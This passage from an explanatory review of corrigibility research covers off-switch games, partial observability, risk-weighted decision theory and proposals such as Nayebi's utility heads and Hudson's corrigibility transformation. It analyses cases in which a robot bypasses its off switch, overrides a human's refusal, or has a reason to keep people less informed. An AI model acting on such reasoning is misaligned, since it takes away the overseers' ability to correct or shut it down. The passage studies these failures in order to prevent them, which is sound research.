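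The mild failures all depend on that last condition. Carey's gardener, with its wrong sign, doesn't pause when the owner objects. The commenter who thought misspecification mattered more than human irrationality made the related point that a robot in an assistance game lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but not the way it arrives at those beliefs. One of the post's authors replied that they had meant to call only some of the behaviours nearly corrigible, not assistance games in general.

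Shah and colleagues, who defend assistance games, had argued in 2020 that these are better than learning a reward function first and maximizing it afterwards. In the discussion, one of them acknowledged that the paper didn't cover shutdown because it wasn't an advantage of either approach, since the best robot of each kind would tend to avoid being switched off.

### When the robot and the human know different things

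The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Andrew Garber, Russell and other CHAI researchers dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, presented at an AI conference in 2025. In their version, each player sees only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, the two players still share a payoff, and there is still one round in which questions carry no penalty.

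In their main example, someone wants to delete some files, and the robot has a program that might do it. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the program is old code, written for version 1.0, or new code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
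|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

New code crashes the older system, while old code on the newer system merely fails. Not running the program is worth 0.

Suppose the robot always asks. A person with version 1.0 doesn't know which code they would be approving, and saying yes is worth −1 on average, so they say no. A person with version 2.0 says yes, which is worth 2 on average. Half of all people have each version, so a robot that always asks gets 1 on average.

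The robot can do better by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. Running the old code is worth 1 on average. With new code, people on version 1.0 refuse and people on version 2.0 accept and get 5, for an average of 2.5. The strategy is worth 1.75 overall, and Garber and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. The best robot therefore bypasses a rational human half the time, even though its prior is correct and it doesn't know whether its action will help or harm.

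The problem goes away if the robot can tell the person which code it has. The person then makes the right decision in all four cases, which is worth 2, and the robot can always leave the decision to them. The two also get 2 if the person instead tells the robot their version number and the robot decides alone. In general, a player who knows everything useful the other knows can safely make the decision. The 2016 theorem is the special case in which that player is the human.

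It might seem to follow that designers can make a robot defer more by telling people more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a variant that has three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, all equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

A robot can do better by deferring to people less when they know more. If people can see only the first digit of their version number, the best robot always asks. People with version 1 refuse, people with version 2 accept, and the average payoff is 1. If people can see the whole number, always asking yields an average of about 1.17, but running code A without asking and asking only about code B yields 1.33. The second strategy asks half as often and runs the program in every case except the one with a payoff of -5. People couldn't single out that case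 when they couldn't tell version 1.0 from 1.1.

Other changes can backfire in the same way. A robot may defer less if it knows less or if its human can send it fewer messages. Letting the robot say more can also reduce deference if it still can't say everything. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* constructs games in which one extra message takes the robot from always waiting to almost never waiting.

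Part of the explanation is that being asked a question gives a person information. In the first example, a person who knows the robot's strategy can tell from being asked that the code is new. But they would give the same answers if they ignored this and judged only by their own version number, so the robot would still do best to bypass them. Garber and colleagues show that when people ignore what a question implies, giving them better information can even lower the payoff. A robot might then have a reason to keep them less informed.

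These results contradict any claim that uncertainty about people's wishes is enough to make a robot leave its switch alone. They also fit the defenders' view that a good assistant would sometimes bypass the switch, since doing so raises the person's payoff from 1 to 1.75. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to worry anyway. First, it is useful to know when a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoff may leave out part of what people care about, because most ways of writing payoffs can't express complicated preferences. The second reason is close to the critics' own, and Russell is a coauthor of the paper that gives it.

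The researchers prove that such games exist but don't know whether similar situations are common elsewhere. They also prove that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general, so real people and machines may not find it.

### Assumptions about how the robot reasons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained their theorem by comparing it to the rule that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good proved a well-known version of that rule in 1967. Neth examines which assumptions the rule needs and whether a real machine would meet them.

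One requirement is that the robot maximizes expected utility. Some decision theories give more weight to bad outcomes, and a designer might prefer them for a machine meant to be careful. Neth points out that a machine using such a theory can sometimes do better, by its own standards, by avoiding information. One such theory is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability, such as the square.

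Suppose an action is worth 10 with a probability of 90 per cent and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has a risk-weighted value of

−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2

The robot can first ask a rather unreliable adviser and then decide for itself. In 100 such cases the adviser would say yes 92 times, of which 7 are mistakes, and no 8 times, of which 5 are mistakes. After a "no", the action has a 5 in 8 chance of being good, and its risk-weighted value is about −2.2. The robot would therefore hold back. If it plans to ask, it can expect to get 10 in 85 cases, 0 in 8 cases and −10 in 7 cases, which has a value of

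−10 + 0.93² × 10 + 0.85² × 10 ≈ 5.9

This is less than 6.2, so the robot prefers not to ask. It knows that it would obey a "no", and that the "no" would be wrong more often than right.

Good's rule also requires the robot to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is too slow for large problems, so real machines have to approximate it, and a capable machine would presumably know this. According to Neth, a robot that thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly will face some situation in which it ought to turn down free information.

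These points don't affect the original theorem as long as the human is rational and the robot is bound by the answer. Waiting then gives the better of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be, so even a very risk-averse robot has no reason to avoid it. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the objection works when the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself. If the answer is binding, the problem is that it may be misleading.

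To show this, Neth adapts Russell's example of the hotel-booking assistant. The assistant believes the hotel is worth something between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 40. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking and obeying is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

so the assistant books without asking if e is above about 1.2 per cent. The owner might give a wrong answer because of a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception.

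Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found that human error weakens the incentive to wait. The hotel example also shows that an assistant can be willing to listen without being willing to obey. At an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7. But if the assistant can ask and then do as it likes, it loses nothing by asking. After a "no", there is still a 16 per cent chance that the owner would enjoy the hotel, and booking it is worth 2.8 on average, so the assistant books the room despite the refusal.

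Neth concludes from this that if people's answers can mislead the robot, its obedience depends on its prior. Designers were supposed to leave the robot unsure of its reward function because they didn't know how to write the right one, but the right prior is presumably just as hard to write. Carey and Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion by supposing that the prior was wrong, while Neth's argument works even when the prior is reasonable.

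Neth challenges Russell's hope for provably beneficial AI. A proof that relies on strong assumptions, such as flawless updating and perfect access to people's preferences, may not apply to any machine that somebody builds, and weaker assumptions may leave little to prove. To the reply that failures to defer might be very rare, Neth answers that nobody has given a good reason to think so, and that a single failure could do permanent harm. In an example from Russell, a machine stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth does not object to the broader idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along.

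### Making deference part of the objective

The robots described so far defer only when they expect deferring to serve the human's goals. Two proposals from 2025 instead make deference part of the robot's objective, so it no longer depends on the robot's beliefs about those goals.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five separate scores, called utility heads, in order of importance:

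1. **Deference.** The robot gets 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets 1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing other features of the situation, compared with doing nothing. One of these features is whether it still has the same values.
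5. **The task.** It gets the ordinary reward for being useful.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that safety always comes before the task. Suppose everything in the attic is worth between -20 and 20, the task has a weight of 1 and deference has a weight of 150. Waiting instead of acting adds 300 to the sum through the deference score, while the task can change the sum by at most 40. So the robot waits, however sure it is about the letters and however often it expects the owner to be wrong.

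Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best robot always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. This holds for any division of knowledge between robot and human and any rate of human error, so it covers the cases above in which the uncertain robots failed. With a wrong sign in its task score, Carey's gardener would still favour clearing the garden, but it would wait for permission, and a gain of 0.01 would no longer be enough to make it bypass the switch. But a wrong sign in the deference score would produce a robot that never waits. The designers still have to get something exactly right, as they do with Carey's small verified module, though it is much simpler than a prior over everything people might want.

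The guarantee makes the robot less useful. If the file-deleting robot can't say which code it has, always asking gets 1 instead of 1.75. If the owner of the attic answers at random, asking gets 2 instead of 4. Like the robot with the mugs, the robot also asks before everything it does, because any action without approval counts as a failure under the guarantee.

An obedient robot can also do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, and needs two further assumptions to derive benefit from corrigibility. Shutdown must not itself be harmful on average, and the human must refuse any action that their evidence suggests is worse than shutdown. The second assumption is hard to meet for a person supervising a machine that knows more than they do.

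Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to robots that create other robots, but only for extremely impatient ones. Let α₄ be the weight on low impact, γ the discount factor and W the largest total score possible in one round. The theorem requires a safety margin, which can't be larger than α₄, to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). The rules for choosing the weights make W more than 4.5 times α₄. So the requirement can hold only if

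9γ / (1 − γ) < 1

which means that γ is below 0.1. The robot has to value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now.

The theorem also puts an upper bound on the chance of failure when the robot has learned its scores imperfectly. With such a low γ, this bound grows more than tenfold with each extra round, so it is more than a billion times as high for ten rounds as for one. The accompanying guarantee of benefit holds only if the robot's worst expected result on the task is as good as the best possible result. The theorem doesn't cover robots that care about the distant future, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's objection and the 100-round example.

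Nayebi first described the scheme as the "first implementable framework for corrigibility", and in the version published in February 2026 as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Nayebi adds in that version that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine, such as a hacked one, will ever break the conditions. Checking whether it breaks them within a limited number of steps is feasible.

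Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for turning a goal into one that accepts updates. Hudson sets a strict standard, under which people can change the goal at any time and in any way. If the robot in charge of the marsh met this standard, the residents could add the use that its designers had forgotten, even after the robot had settled on a forest. Christiano thought people wanted this kind of insurance from corrigibility.

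Hudson warns that even a machine that accepts updates may do a lot of damage before anyone can ask for a change, as this robot would have if it had already drained the marsh. It might also block shutdown accidentally, perhaps by parking a digger in front of the switch. Hudson suggests adding incentives to act cautiously. If the robot's goal affects the world directly and not only through its actions, for instance because people treat the robot differently once they know its goal, pursuing that goal may not be the best way to achieve it.

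Both proposals give the robot something useful to do and then protect people's ability to correct it. Max Harms, who shares MIRI's view of the danger from superintelligent AI, considers this combination fragile. He argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that a goal such as curing cancer gives a machine reasons to resist correction, which then have to be counteracted. Nayebi's weights counteract them in an ideal robot, but a developer who trains a neural network can't assume that the network will follow those weights. Harms would train a machine with corrigibility as its only goal. It would obey the people in charge, and would work on a cure for cancer only because they had asked it to. It would also try to change no more than it had to and tell them about anything that might be going wrong.
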